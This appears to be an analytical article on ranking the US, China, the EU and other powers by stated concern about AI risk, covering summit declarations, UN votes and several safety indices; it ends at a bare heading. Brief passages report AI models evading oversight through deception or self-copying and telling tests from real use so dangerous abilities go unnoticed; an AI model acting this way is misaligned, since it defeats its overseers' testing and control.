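# Ranking the major AI powers by their stated concern about AI risk

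## The governments compared and what they have signed

A ranking of AI powers by stated concern orders governments by how serious they publicly say the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is, how authoritative those statements are and how persistently they make them. Analysts build such rankings from speeches, strategies, declarations and laws. Because talking is easier than acting, a careful ranking separately records the binding duties each government imposes, the public bodies it funds and the sacrifices it accepts to back its words. The simplest evidence to start with is a series of joint texts, beginning in November 2023, that governments with very different politics signed or declined to sign.

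### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, whereas older AI did one job. An agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Which systems count as frontier AI changes as the technology advances. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, ties the term to what "today's most advanced models" can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues for the China-based World Internet Conference, likewise sets no threshold of size or computing power.

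Officials use the word "risk" for different things, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge who is worried about what. One meaning is harm that is already happening, such as fraud, fake intimate images, and biased decisions about jobs or credit. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the criminal uses as well documented, though it found little systematic data on how common they are.

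A separate concern is mass-casualty misuse, in which a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon or disable infrastructure that people depend on to stay alive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. They added that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues wrote that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe were still poorly understood.

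Analysts of government statements need "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of mass casualties or damage that is very hard to reverse, whether from misuse, accident or loss of control. This excludes everyday fraud, however widespread. "Systemic risk" has two meanings in documents that readers will want to compare. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of wide deployment on society, such as lost jobs. In the European Union's AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which is much closer to catastrophic risk.

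### Which powers, and why

A major AI power is a state, counting the European Union as one, that builds frontier AI, controls much of the computing power behind it, or sets rules its developers must follow. The United States and China clearly qualify. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities were still mainly in those two countries in August 2026, according to *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House.

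Exact national shares are harder to find. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts AI supercomputers that states own wholly or partly. By 2025 China had 85, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41, the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27, and South Asia 2. These figures don't rank total computing power, because they exclude the clusters of private companies, which own most of the world's large-scale AI capacity. American strength is mostly private. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, while federal contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

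The twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues chose as examples give a rough picture of which countries make models. Five are Chinese (from the makers of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Hunyuan), three are American (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), and Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland have one each. The list is not meant as a ranking, but China and the United States lead here too.

The European Union belongs in the comparison mainly for its rules. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, wherever the provider has its headquarters, if the model goes on the European market. The United Kingdom has less computing and fewer developers than the two leaders, but it began the summit series and built the first AI safety institute. It also accounted for $1.6 billion of the roughly $3.7 billion in public AI contracts that Stanford HAI traced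 across Europe between 2013 and 2024. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh credited Britain and the United States with the strongest technical expertise on major AI security problems. (He is also a co-lead of the World Internet Conference report.)

Among the smaller powers, South Korea has its own AI developers and hosted the second summit, in Seoul. Japan launched the Hiroshima Process during its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies. That process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which leaders at the Seoul summit supported. India has the weakest case if judged by computing power, but it is included because it hosted the 2026 summit and because developers who want its very large market have to follow its rules.

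### From a speech to an enforcement decision

A state can express concern about AI in ways that carry very different weight. A speech carries the least, because it commits only the speaker. Two remarks published in the same RUSI article, for example, created no duty for anyone. At the Paris summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, announced "I am not here to talk about AI safety", while Peter Kyle, as British technology secretary, called the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic".

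A joint declaration counts for a little more, because officials have negotiated its wording and other governments can quote it back to them later, but no court enforces it. A national strategy is a government's instructions to itself about which ministries should act and where money should go. The United States issued one, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025. Stanford HAI warns that a published strategy is evidence of intent and doesn't show whether anyone carried it out.

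Voluntary agreements with firms come next. Sixteen AI companies, including American, Chinese, European and Middle Eastern ones, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. A company that breaks such a promise damages its reputation and perhaps loses some goodwill with regulators. The distinction between voluntary and binding is not always clear, though. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it exists to help firms comply with a law.

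A law imposes duties that outlast the minister who proposed them, and repealing it normally takes another vote. An executive order is easier to reverse. In January 2025 a new American president rescinded his predecessor's AI directives by signing an order of his own. Enforcement decisions rank highest on the scale. In these, a regulator applies the law to a named company by demanding documents, fining it or ordering a model off the market, and the government accepts a dispute with that company and possibly with its home country.

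China's labelling rules for AI-generated content and the American Take It Down Act, on intimate imagery published without consent, are both binding, which makes them stronger instruments than any speech about weapons or loss of control. But both deal with present harms, so they are not evidence of concern about catastrophe.

An AI safety institute does not fit neatly on this scale because it is a public body, set up to test advanced AI models and study their risks. The term applies here whatever the institute's official name, as Britain's now has "security" in its title instead of "safety". According to the UK Government, the United States, Japan and Singapore had created their own institutes by May 2024. The Seoul texts describe the work as research, testing, guidance for developers, and the exchange of methods and test data with institutes abroad. Those texts do not give an institute the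 power to stop a company from releasing a model. Its influence depends on the access that companies allow it and on what other parts of government do with its findings.

### The joint texts, from Bletchley to Geneva

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as risks, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration is carefully worded. It refers only to potential harm and does not use the word "existential". The signatories promised shared research and national policies that may differ from country to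 country. A smaller group, without China, also met ten AI companies to discuss testing new models. That meeting produced the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair.

The AI Seoul Summit produced three texts in May 2024, all reprinted in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China or India, signed a short declaration that put safety beside innovation and inclusivity, with an annex on scientific cooperation. The next day, 27 countries, including India, and the EU signed a Ministerial Statement with stronger language. It replaces the word "catastrophic" with "severe risks", which ministers defined as the risks from a model that gives meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight through deception,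 manipulation or copying itself without permission.

That is more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. Ministers also hoped to have proposals ready by the next summit for common risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. China took part in the Seoul discussions but signed none of the three texts. However, a 2026 report by Zeng and colleagues, whose writing group was largely based in Beijing, defines catastrophic risk in a way that largely matches the ministers' list, and includes loss of control, deception and self-replication. The report disclaims any national position, so it does not count as a commitment by China.

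The third meeting, which France renamed the AI Action Summit, did not produce the thresholds. The Paris statement of February 2025, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), does not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. The word "risks" appears once, in reference to "information integrity". The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission signed. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did too little on national security. RUSI also relayed a report in the Times that American negotiators had insisted on keeping existential risk out of the statement.

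A year later, nearly everyone came back to endorse the New Delhi Declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88 at the close, so a few seem to have joined afterwards. The United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran all endorsed it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk" or "safety". It comes closest to those subjects in a passage on secure and trustworthy AI, where the participants recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

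The United Nations has a separate process. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where all member states can talk. The meeting summary, United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records a lone American vote against, but that vote was on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics.

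The United States objected to the panel in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its 40 members. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The United Nations noted that Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held. Because the vote was about who would sit on the panel, a vote against was not a statement about how dangerous AI is.

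The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, as the United Nations (2026) had announced. The European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), describes it as the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. In practice, 163 countries sent delegations. The meeting produced a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments did not sign. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as the gap between rich and poor countries, infrastructure, human rights, children and cooperation. Catastrophic risk is not among them, although a short list is weak evidence about what delegates said.

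The table shows the wording alongside the main powers' choices. For Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, it records only that they neither opposed the panel nor abstained. The UN's tally does not name the 117 states that voted in favour, and 72 members did not vote, so each of these four may have done either.

| Text | On catastrophic risk | US | China | EU | UK | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
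| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; misuse and control | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Safety in general terms | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks": chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
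| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | None | Declined | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | None; no "risk" or "safety" | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN vote on panel members, Feb 2026 | Not at issue | Against | For | Has no vote; members vote | Not against or abstaining | Not against or abstaining | Not against or abstaining | Not against or abstaining |
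| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Co-chairs' summary | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign |

The risk language in the second column became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul, although the most alarming adjective was dropped, and then almost disappeared at Paris. By New Delhi, general safety terms were gone too. Over the same period, the number of participants more than tripled and the host's priorities changed each time, so much of the change may reflect what a much larger group could agree on under a different chair.

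Some evidence supports that reading. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit and has separate sections on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to it. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and pointed to the report's coverage of model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi Declaration mentions neither evaluations nor thresholds. China, the EU, Japan and South Korea also nominated experts to the report's advisory panel. The United States is not on the report's list of nominating governments.

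All four summits covered only civilian uses of AI, a limit that the Paris signatories included in a note at the top of their statement. Evidence of a government's views on autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command has to come from other documents.

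## Choosing what to measure and reading the existing rankings

Signatures are easy to count, and published rankings of countries rely on them. The rankings usually combine signatures with other easy counts, such as research papers, patents and institutes, into one total for each country. A top total could mean that the country's government is worried about AI, that it is well equipped to deal with AI, or only that the country has many computer scientists.

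### Four things that rankings mix

A government's speeches, strategies and declarations are the most direct evidence of its stated concern. Its promises, such as a signed joint text or a published plan to test new models, are a narrower measure.

A government's capacity depends on its staff, money, computing power, technical skill and legal authority. A country can have plenty of all of these even if no minister has mentioned loss of control of AI. A government's record consists of the models it has tested, the companies it has fined, the rules it has enforced and the exports it has given up.

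Laws are hard to classify because passing one is an act even if nobody enforces it, so it makes sense to record the law and its enforcement separately.

A government's words, promises, ability and actions on AI risk often don't match. Britain, which found the Paris text too weak on national security, refused to sign it, and that refusal would be recorded as a lack of engagement in a count of signatures. A ranking of stated concern therefore has to start from what governments say, use their promises as supporting evidence, and leave ability and action to the separate record of how far they back their words.

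### The Global Index for AI Safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by Zeng, Lu and colleagues in Beijing, is the existing ranking closest to the subject. Its lead author, Yi Zeng, also co-leads the World Internet Conference programme on frontier AI. The index scores 40 countries out of 100 on their "readiness" to deal with AI safety. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7), South Korea (70.3) and Japan (66.6). Singapore and Canada came next. France (54.5) and Germany (49.4) scored highest among EU members, and India was fifteenth with 27.5. The European Union has no score of its own, which is a serious gap in a comparison of the major AI powers because its most important AI law applies to the whole bloc.

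The total combines six groups of indicators, which the team calls pillars.

| Pillar | What the team counted | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | A UN agency's cybersecurity index; reported AI incidents | Conditions in the country |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortia | Ability |
| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | Promises and legal duties |
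| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | Ability |
| International participation | Ten declarations, meetings and open letters | Promises, by governments and by private people |
| Existential safety preemption | Government strategy (60%); company grades (40%) | Words and plans, but every government scored nothing |

The last pillar matters most here. The team looked for governments with a strategy for preventing existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival. They found none and marked government engagement "absent" for all 40 countries, so the only component that dealt directly with governments' thinking about the gravest dangers did not distinguish between them.

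"Absent" refers to strategy, and a government without a strategy may still have stated concern about AI risk. More than half of the 40 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which includes a phrase about catastrophic harm. The index found that no government had a strategy in early 2025, but this is not proof that none was concerned.

Company grades make up the other 40% of that pillar. The team took the grades for "existential safety strategy" from the 2024 edition of the Future of Life Institute's company report card, whose latest edition is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic's D+, OpenAI's D-, and the Fs for xAI and Meta counted toward the United States' score. Google DeepMind's D counted toward Britain's, where the company has its headquarters, although its owner is American. Zhipu AI's F counted toward China's. The other 37 countries had no graded company. Any differences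 between countries on this pillar therefore reflect the plans of six firms.

Government strategy did not affect the order, so the order came from institutions, laws, papers, patents, signatures, and the cybersecurity and incident figures. Institutions seem to account for much of the order, since the team credited nine of the 40 countries with a national AI safety body, and eight of those nine fill the top eight places. No country scored between 27.9 and 40.2, a gap wider than the one between first and fifth place.

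The ninth country is Argentina, which finished thirteenth, just ahead of Italy and India. Argentina has no entry in the team's list of laws and frameworks and no tick in the team's table of international participation. Its place is most likely due to its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, created in 2024. For this unit, the team cites an Argentine government page about new tools against cybercrime. That kind of police work may be useful, but it has little in common with testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

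The laws have a similar problem, because none of those listed for China, Britain or the United States dealt specifically with advanced AI. The team listed the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 for China, the Online Safety Act of 2023 for Britain, and a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats for the United States. It acknowledged that most of the laws it found were about cybersecurity and information security. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, appears under neither France nor Germany, and France's entry has no law. The main text also conflicts with the appendix. It names New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a technical framework, but the appendix lists only a framework for New Zealand and lists both for Singapore.

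Scores on the research pillar largely reflect size. China had 9,521 papers on AI safety and the United States 9,319, together more than half of the total for the 40 countries. Germany and Britain had about 1,800 each, and South Korea 653. The team found the papers by searching a computer science database with keywords based on the *International AI Safety Report*, helped by a Chinese language model, DeepSeek-R1. The leading subjects were alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and the security of private data, which has little to do with catastrophe. As a share of each country's AI research, the leaders were Singapore at 9.1%, Saudi Arabia at 8.3% and the United Arab Emirates at 7.7%. Both the counts and the shares are poor evidence of what governments fear, because the researchers who choose these subjects are mostly not officials.

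A country with many recorded AI incidents gets a lower score, on the reasoning that it is under more pressure. This penalizes countries that use AI widely, since they will have more incidents. It can also make a secretive country look safe, because only incidents that become public can be counted.

### What counted as taking part

The participation pillar seems to be the nearest thing to a record of what governments have said. It has ten columns. Five concern governments: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, two texts on military AI from 2023 and 2024, and the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other five cover companies, scientists and civil society: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, three meetings of a scientists' forum called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the Statement on AI Risk, a 2023 open letter from the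 Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

Individuals signed that letter, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. A country got a tick if it had a signatory, so 29 countries have a tick for the letter, compared with 23 for Bletchley. It is the only tick for ten countries, including Russia, Sweden, Poland and South Africa. A Russian who signed an American letter did not speak for the Russian government, and may well have disagreed with it.

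Separating the two halves of the table changes the picture of China most. China has seven ticks out of ten, the same as South Korea and one more than Japan, but only two of them are for things its government joined, Bletchley and the 2023 military text. South Korea, Japan, the United States, Britain, Singapore and France each have all five government ticks. China's lower government count doesn't mean Beijing was less concerned, since attendance at a meeting of institutes also depends on whom the organisers invite. Even so, only the left-hand half of the table is useful as evidence about governments.

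The scoring is also a problem. The team scored each country's raw number of activities by a percentile method, which places countries relative to one another. A government's score can therefore fall because other governments signed something, even though its own policy hasn't changed. This may be acceptable for measuring readiness, but it makes little sense for measuring concern, because one government's worry doesn't shrink when another's grows.

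### First place in February 2025

The team released the index on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after Donald Trump took office. Both American safety bodies on the team's list, the AI Safety Institute and the consortium of companies and universities attached to it, dated from the previous administration. Every item in the participation table was from 2023 or 2024.

The Paris summit followed on 10 and 11 February (Yoder and Randolph, 2025, *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*). The United States, which ranks first on readiness, refused to sign the summit declaration. That refusal and Vance's speech in effect told the other governments that the United States wanted to discuss something different.

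The two facts are compatible because the index measured what the United States had already built, and an institute with staff and test methods doesn't close the day a new president takes office. A new government's attitude can change within hours, but counts of institutions, papers and past signatures take years to reflect the change. The first place therefore reflected the previous government's record rather than American concern that month.

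If the team had waited a week and added the Paris statement as an eleventh column, China would have gained a tick, and the United States and Britain would each have got a cross. These marks would have shown little about fear of AI, because the statement left out catastrophic risk and signing it is evidence of willingness to cooperate. *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece from the Chinese state news service ECNS, uses the signatures in much the same way, citing China's signature and the American and British refusals as evidence for its claim that China's approach combines openness with safety.

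### Wider indices of governance and readiness

Other indices are broader and less relevant to the question. The safety index borrowed its framework from a broader project, the AI Governance International Evaluation (AGILE). The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) divides 40 countries into three tiers. The countries differed widely in several areas, including governance instruments and the level of AI development. Because the index counts AI development, a strong AI industry raises a country's governance score.

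The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) lists Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea among AGILE's top performers. It attributes their success to flexible mechanisms such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes are a sign of an active regulator, but a government might set one up because it fears AI or because it wants new products on the market sooner, so a good AGILE score could reflect either motive.

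The Global Index on Responsible AI has a different purpose and a much larger sample, with 135 countries in its second edition. It covers five areas related to human rights: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, worked with 135 regional experts. Its announcement, carried in Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, puts the average score at roughly 35 out of 100. The weakest area was governments' use of AI in services such as welfare, housing and policing.

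Unlike the Beijing safety index, this index covers whether there is evidence that governments are carrying out their rules. It records such evidence for only 55% of active frameworks, and for 45% of those in the Global South. Scoring governments on published documents therefore risks giving them credit for action when nearly half of active frameworks have no visible implementation.

The responsible AI index is of little use, though, for measuring stated concern about catastrophe. A government that prepared carefully for AI-assisted biological attacks could still get a low score for neglecting the rights of welfare claimants. Another could score well by protecting its citizens from biased algorithms, even if it never considered loss of control. The data also cover only 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, so they exclude the New Delhi summit and everything else in 2026.

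In the Government AI Readiness Index, produced by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, "readiness" has a different meaning. *Government AI Readiness Analysis*, a third-party breakdown of the 2025 edition, describes the index as an assessment of how prepared 193 governments are to use AI in public services. Ethics and regulation make up one of several components, alongside strategy, data, digital infrastructure and skills. A government that wanted to put AI into every ministry quickly, with no interest in testing it for dangerous capabilities, could score well on most of these. Analysts sometimes cite readiness indices side by side, which in this case would combine preparedness to use AI with preparedness to withstand it.

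A fourth index, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, rates countries on how well their AI policies and practices align with democratic values. The first worldwide assessment rated 30 countries on 12 metrics. The centre later expanded the list to 50, and the current edition sorts countries into tiers. Because the index measures alignment with democratic values, it will tend to favour democracies whatever their governments think about catastrophic risk.

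The newest of these rankings came out in Shanghai in July 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University scored 40 economies on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The four categories count equally and are divided into 37 indicators. The United States came first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). "Governance" in this index includes the supply of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the number of languages that models handle, and help with digital infrastructure for poorer countries. In a safety ranking, supplying open-weight models could count against a government, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

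### The World Internet Conference assessment

The most recent assessment, from November 2026, is also the one most focused on frontier AI. It is part of the World Internet Conference report by Zeng and colleagues, who examined 24 countries on six dimensions and 22 narrower indicators. They define governance readiness as how prepared a country is for frontier AI risks, judged by arrangements that outsiders can verify, including laws, institutions, standards, testing, compliance, incident reporting and international cooperation.

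Most of the 24 countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and testing, verifying that developers comply, and holding anyone accountable. On some indicators, at most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had what the team calls "relatively stable arrangements". These indicators include the ability to limit what an AI system may do once it is in use, systems for reporting incidents and near misses, and the security of data, supply chains and open-source software.

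A stable arrangement is a stricter test than a document, because a country can have an institute, a strategy and many signatures and still lack a working channel for companies to report dangerous failures. The team also considered incident reporting one of the most evident gaps, along with emergency response, learning from past incidents and joint exercises across borders. These areas are useful for a ranking that separates words from backing, because a government gets little publicity from a reporting channel and has to pay staff to run it.

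The team relied on public information, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026. This favours governments that publish a lot. A country whose security agency tests models in secret may be better prepared than it looks. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 14 September, in time for the report's chapter on risks but two weeks too late for the readiness assessment. The Beijing safety index, which listed the original framework from September 2024, was up to date in February 2025 but two versions behind within twenty months.

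Zeng and colleagues also warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking or a judgment of any country's capacity. The earlier safety index came with a milder disclaimer. Its makers wrote that they did not want to sort countries into paragons and laggards, but they printed 40 scores to one decimal place in descending order, so readers were bound to treat the index as a league table.

There are good reasons for refusing to rank. Only 1.4 points separated the United States from Britain in the safety index, and 1.9 separated Britain from China. With such small gaps, a different choice of ten signatures might have changed the order. An international organisation may also have diplomatic reasons for not ranking its members' governments. The drawback is that readers who want to know how the United States compares with China have to work it out from the individual indicators.

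The table sets the seven indices side by side. In none of them is the main ingredient what governments say about the danger.

| Index | Countries | What it mainly measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Index for AI Safety*, Feb 2025 | 40 | Institutions, laws, research, signatures | Ability, promises |
| *AGILE Index 2025* | 40 | AI development, governance instruments | Ability, promises |
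| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2nd edition | 135 | Rules linked to human rights and whether governments carry them out | Promises, action |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 193 | Preparedness to use AI in public services | Ability |
| AI and Democratic Values index, 2025 | 50 in an early edition | Policies and practices judged by democratic values | Promises, action |
| Fudan governance index, July 2026 | 40 | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness, sustainability | Ability, action |
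| World Internet Conference assessment, Nov 2026 | 24 | Verifiable arrangements for frontier AI risks | Promises, ability |

### Who makes the indices, and for whom

Chinese institutions, or other bodies based in China, produced four of the seven. The safety index, part of the AGILE project, came from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with funding from a national science programme and Beijing's municipal science commission. Six of the index's eleven authors were also in the eleven-person writing group for the November 2026 report. Two assessments may therefore agree because some of the same people wrote them.

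The World Internet Conference, which published the later assessment, describes itself as an international organisation. It says it was established in July 2022 with headquarters in Beijing, and that its initiators include the global mobile operators' association and China's national computer emergency response team (World Internet Conference, 2026). In March it reported that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng heads, was co-organising the safety programme (World Internet Conference, 2026). The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and several European academics, but no American developer of frontier models.

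The Beijing-made safety index put the United States and Britain above China. Its team also accepted a Western non-profit's F for the only Chinese company in the sample, when it could have left the company grades out. Both choices are fair evidence against crude favouritism, which is an obvious concern when one government pays the team doing the ranking.

Putting a rival first doesn't show that a ranking is unbiased, because its makers can still choose indicators that suit their own country. The closer comparison is with South Korea, which finished 2.4 points behind China. South Korea's government had joined all five of the official texts and meetings in the participation table, while China's had joined two. Both countries had a safety body, a law and a framework on the team's lists. China's big advantage was in research, where it had nearly fifteen times as many papers. Counting papers by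 volume favours big countries. It probably helped China keep third place, but it helped the United States just as much, and a team in London using the same database would have got the same numbers.

The Fudan index is harder to judge. It counts open-weight models and digital infrastructure for the Global South, which Chinese companies and Chinese diplomacy supply in quantity, and the Fudan centre presents the inclusion of these indicators as its original contribution. China still came second, which China Daily put in a favourable light by pointing out that it was the only major developing country among the leaders. This doesn't make the indicators illegitimate, since poorer countries have good reason to care about access. But readers should look at the indicators before the rankings, and check how the order changes without the ones a rival would have left out.

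## Collecting and coding official statements

To rank governments directly by stated concern, analysts have to collect and read their official statements. They then code the statements, which means sorting passages into categories according to written rules called a code book. They usually fix a period, list the bodies that speak for each government, and collect those bodies' documents in the original language. After writing the code book, they have two people code every passage separately, settle any disagreements between the two, and publish the passages with their codes. Small choices in this process can change which government looks more worried.

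### Fixing the period and the speakers

The statements collected from each government need to cover the same period, or a government with more years on file will seem to have said more. Readers can also use the closing date to judge when a result may be out of date. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, collected 44 American and Chinese documents in April 2024 and finished analysing them that June. By the time they presented the paper a year later, the executive order on AI that supplied much of their American evidence had been revoked, so their coding, like the Beijing safety index, reflects the previous administration.

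November 2023 is a reasonable start date for a ranking made at the end of 2026. The Bletchley Declaration, issued that month, provides a statement from every main power, and three years is long enough to see whether each power keeps repeating its warnings or drops them.

The list of speakers should include the head of state or government, ministries, agencies, and the legislature when it passes a law. For China, it should also include Communist Party bodies. For the European Union, it should include the Commission, the Parliament, the Council, and the president of the European Council, who spoke for the Union at the United Nations in 2024. The list should exclude companies, as well as individual legislators, since they speak only for themselves.

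Siddiqui and colleagues included companies because they were looking for topics the two countries could discuss and because firms influence policy. Sixteen of their 44 documents are corporate. The team marked 241 relevant passages in the Chinese documents, of which party and state bodies supplied only 82, and 189 in the American documents, of which the executive branch and legislature supplied 163. Anyone who used the totals to measure official attention would be comparing the American government largely with Chinese companies.

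Advisers' views are even easier to mistake for the government's. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered public statements from both countries by searching for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", using Chinese terms for the Chinese statements. They found people in both countries who worried about AI systems escaping human control and about intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself ever faster. They say their search was not systematic. They also looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can show that such statements exist but not how common they are.

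Four of the seven Chinese quotations that Wasil and Durgin print on safety and security come from scholars, and the other three come from a single technical standard. One of the scholars is Yi Zeng, who later led the Beijing safety index. The five American quotations come from members of Congress and two witnesses at Senate hearings (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*). None is from the president or an executive agency. Wasil and Durgin openly mixed experts with officials, and their collection is useful for studying the debate in each country, but most of it can't be used as evidence of what either government thinks.

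Statements by advisers, including professors at state academies, should count as official only when the advisers write in an official advisory role or the government publishes their advice as its own.

### Which documents to collect

A ranking needs strategies, laws, speeches and joint texts, because a government may put its worries in only one of them. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) identifies 95 countries worldwide with a national AI strategy. After excluding documents that were not public or not in English, it codes 74 national strategies, counting updated versions separately, and three regional ones. Support for AI research appears in 71 of the 74 national strategies, and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in 23 and national security in 15.

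Faveri and Bhasin suggest that four in five national AI strategies omit the link between AI and national security because governments often deal with security in separate documents, such as Canada's defence industrial strategy. Their definition of a national AI strategy excluded documents on a single sector, so they didn't count the defence papers. This is usually how a missing document gets mistaken for a lack of concern. The remedy is to record "searched and found nothing" separately from "could not search", and to list the places searched.

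The English-only rule would be a bigger problem in a ranking of major powers, since much of what the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean governments publish has no official English version. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided the problem by having researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals.

The type of document also matters. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They read every document in full and graded its tone and the weight it gives to development and to safety. All 13 national strategies got "high" for development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's got "high" for safety, and six got "low". The risks discussed were mostly near-term, such as disinformation, privacy and lost jobs.

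Ethiopia is the most instructive case for anyone ranking countries, because its strategy was rated "medium to high" on safety and its speeches "low". A study that collected only one kind of document would have missed this difference. Iluobe and Selvan also warn that strategies tend to be too ambitious for a government to carry out in full, and that they had to leave out some speeches because translations weren't available.

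Some official statements are mainly for foreign audiences. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each government tells its own public. A ranking of stated concern should include these joint texts, since they contain some of the clearest official language on catastrophe. Coders should label each passage by audience so that readers can see whether a government gives the same warning at home.

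### Counting mentions at the United Nations

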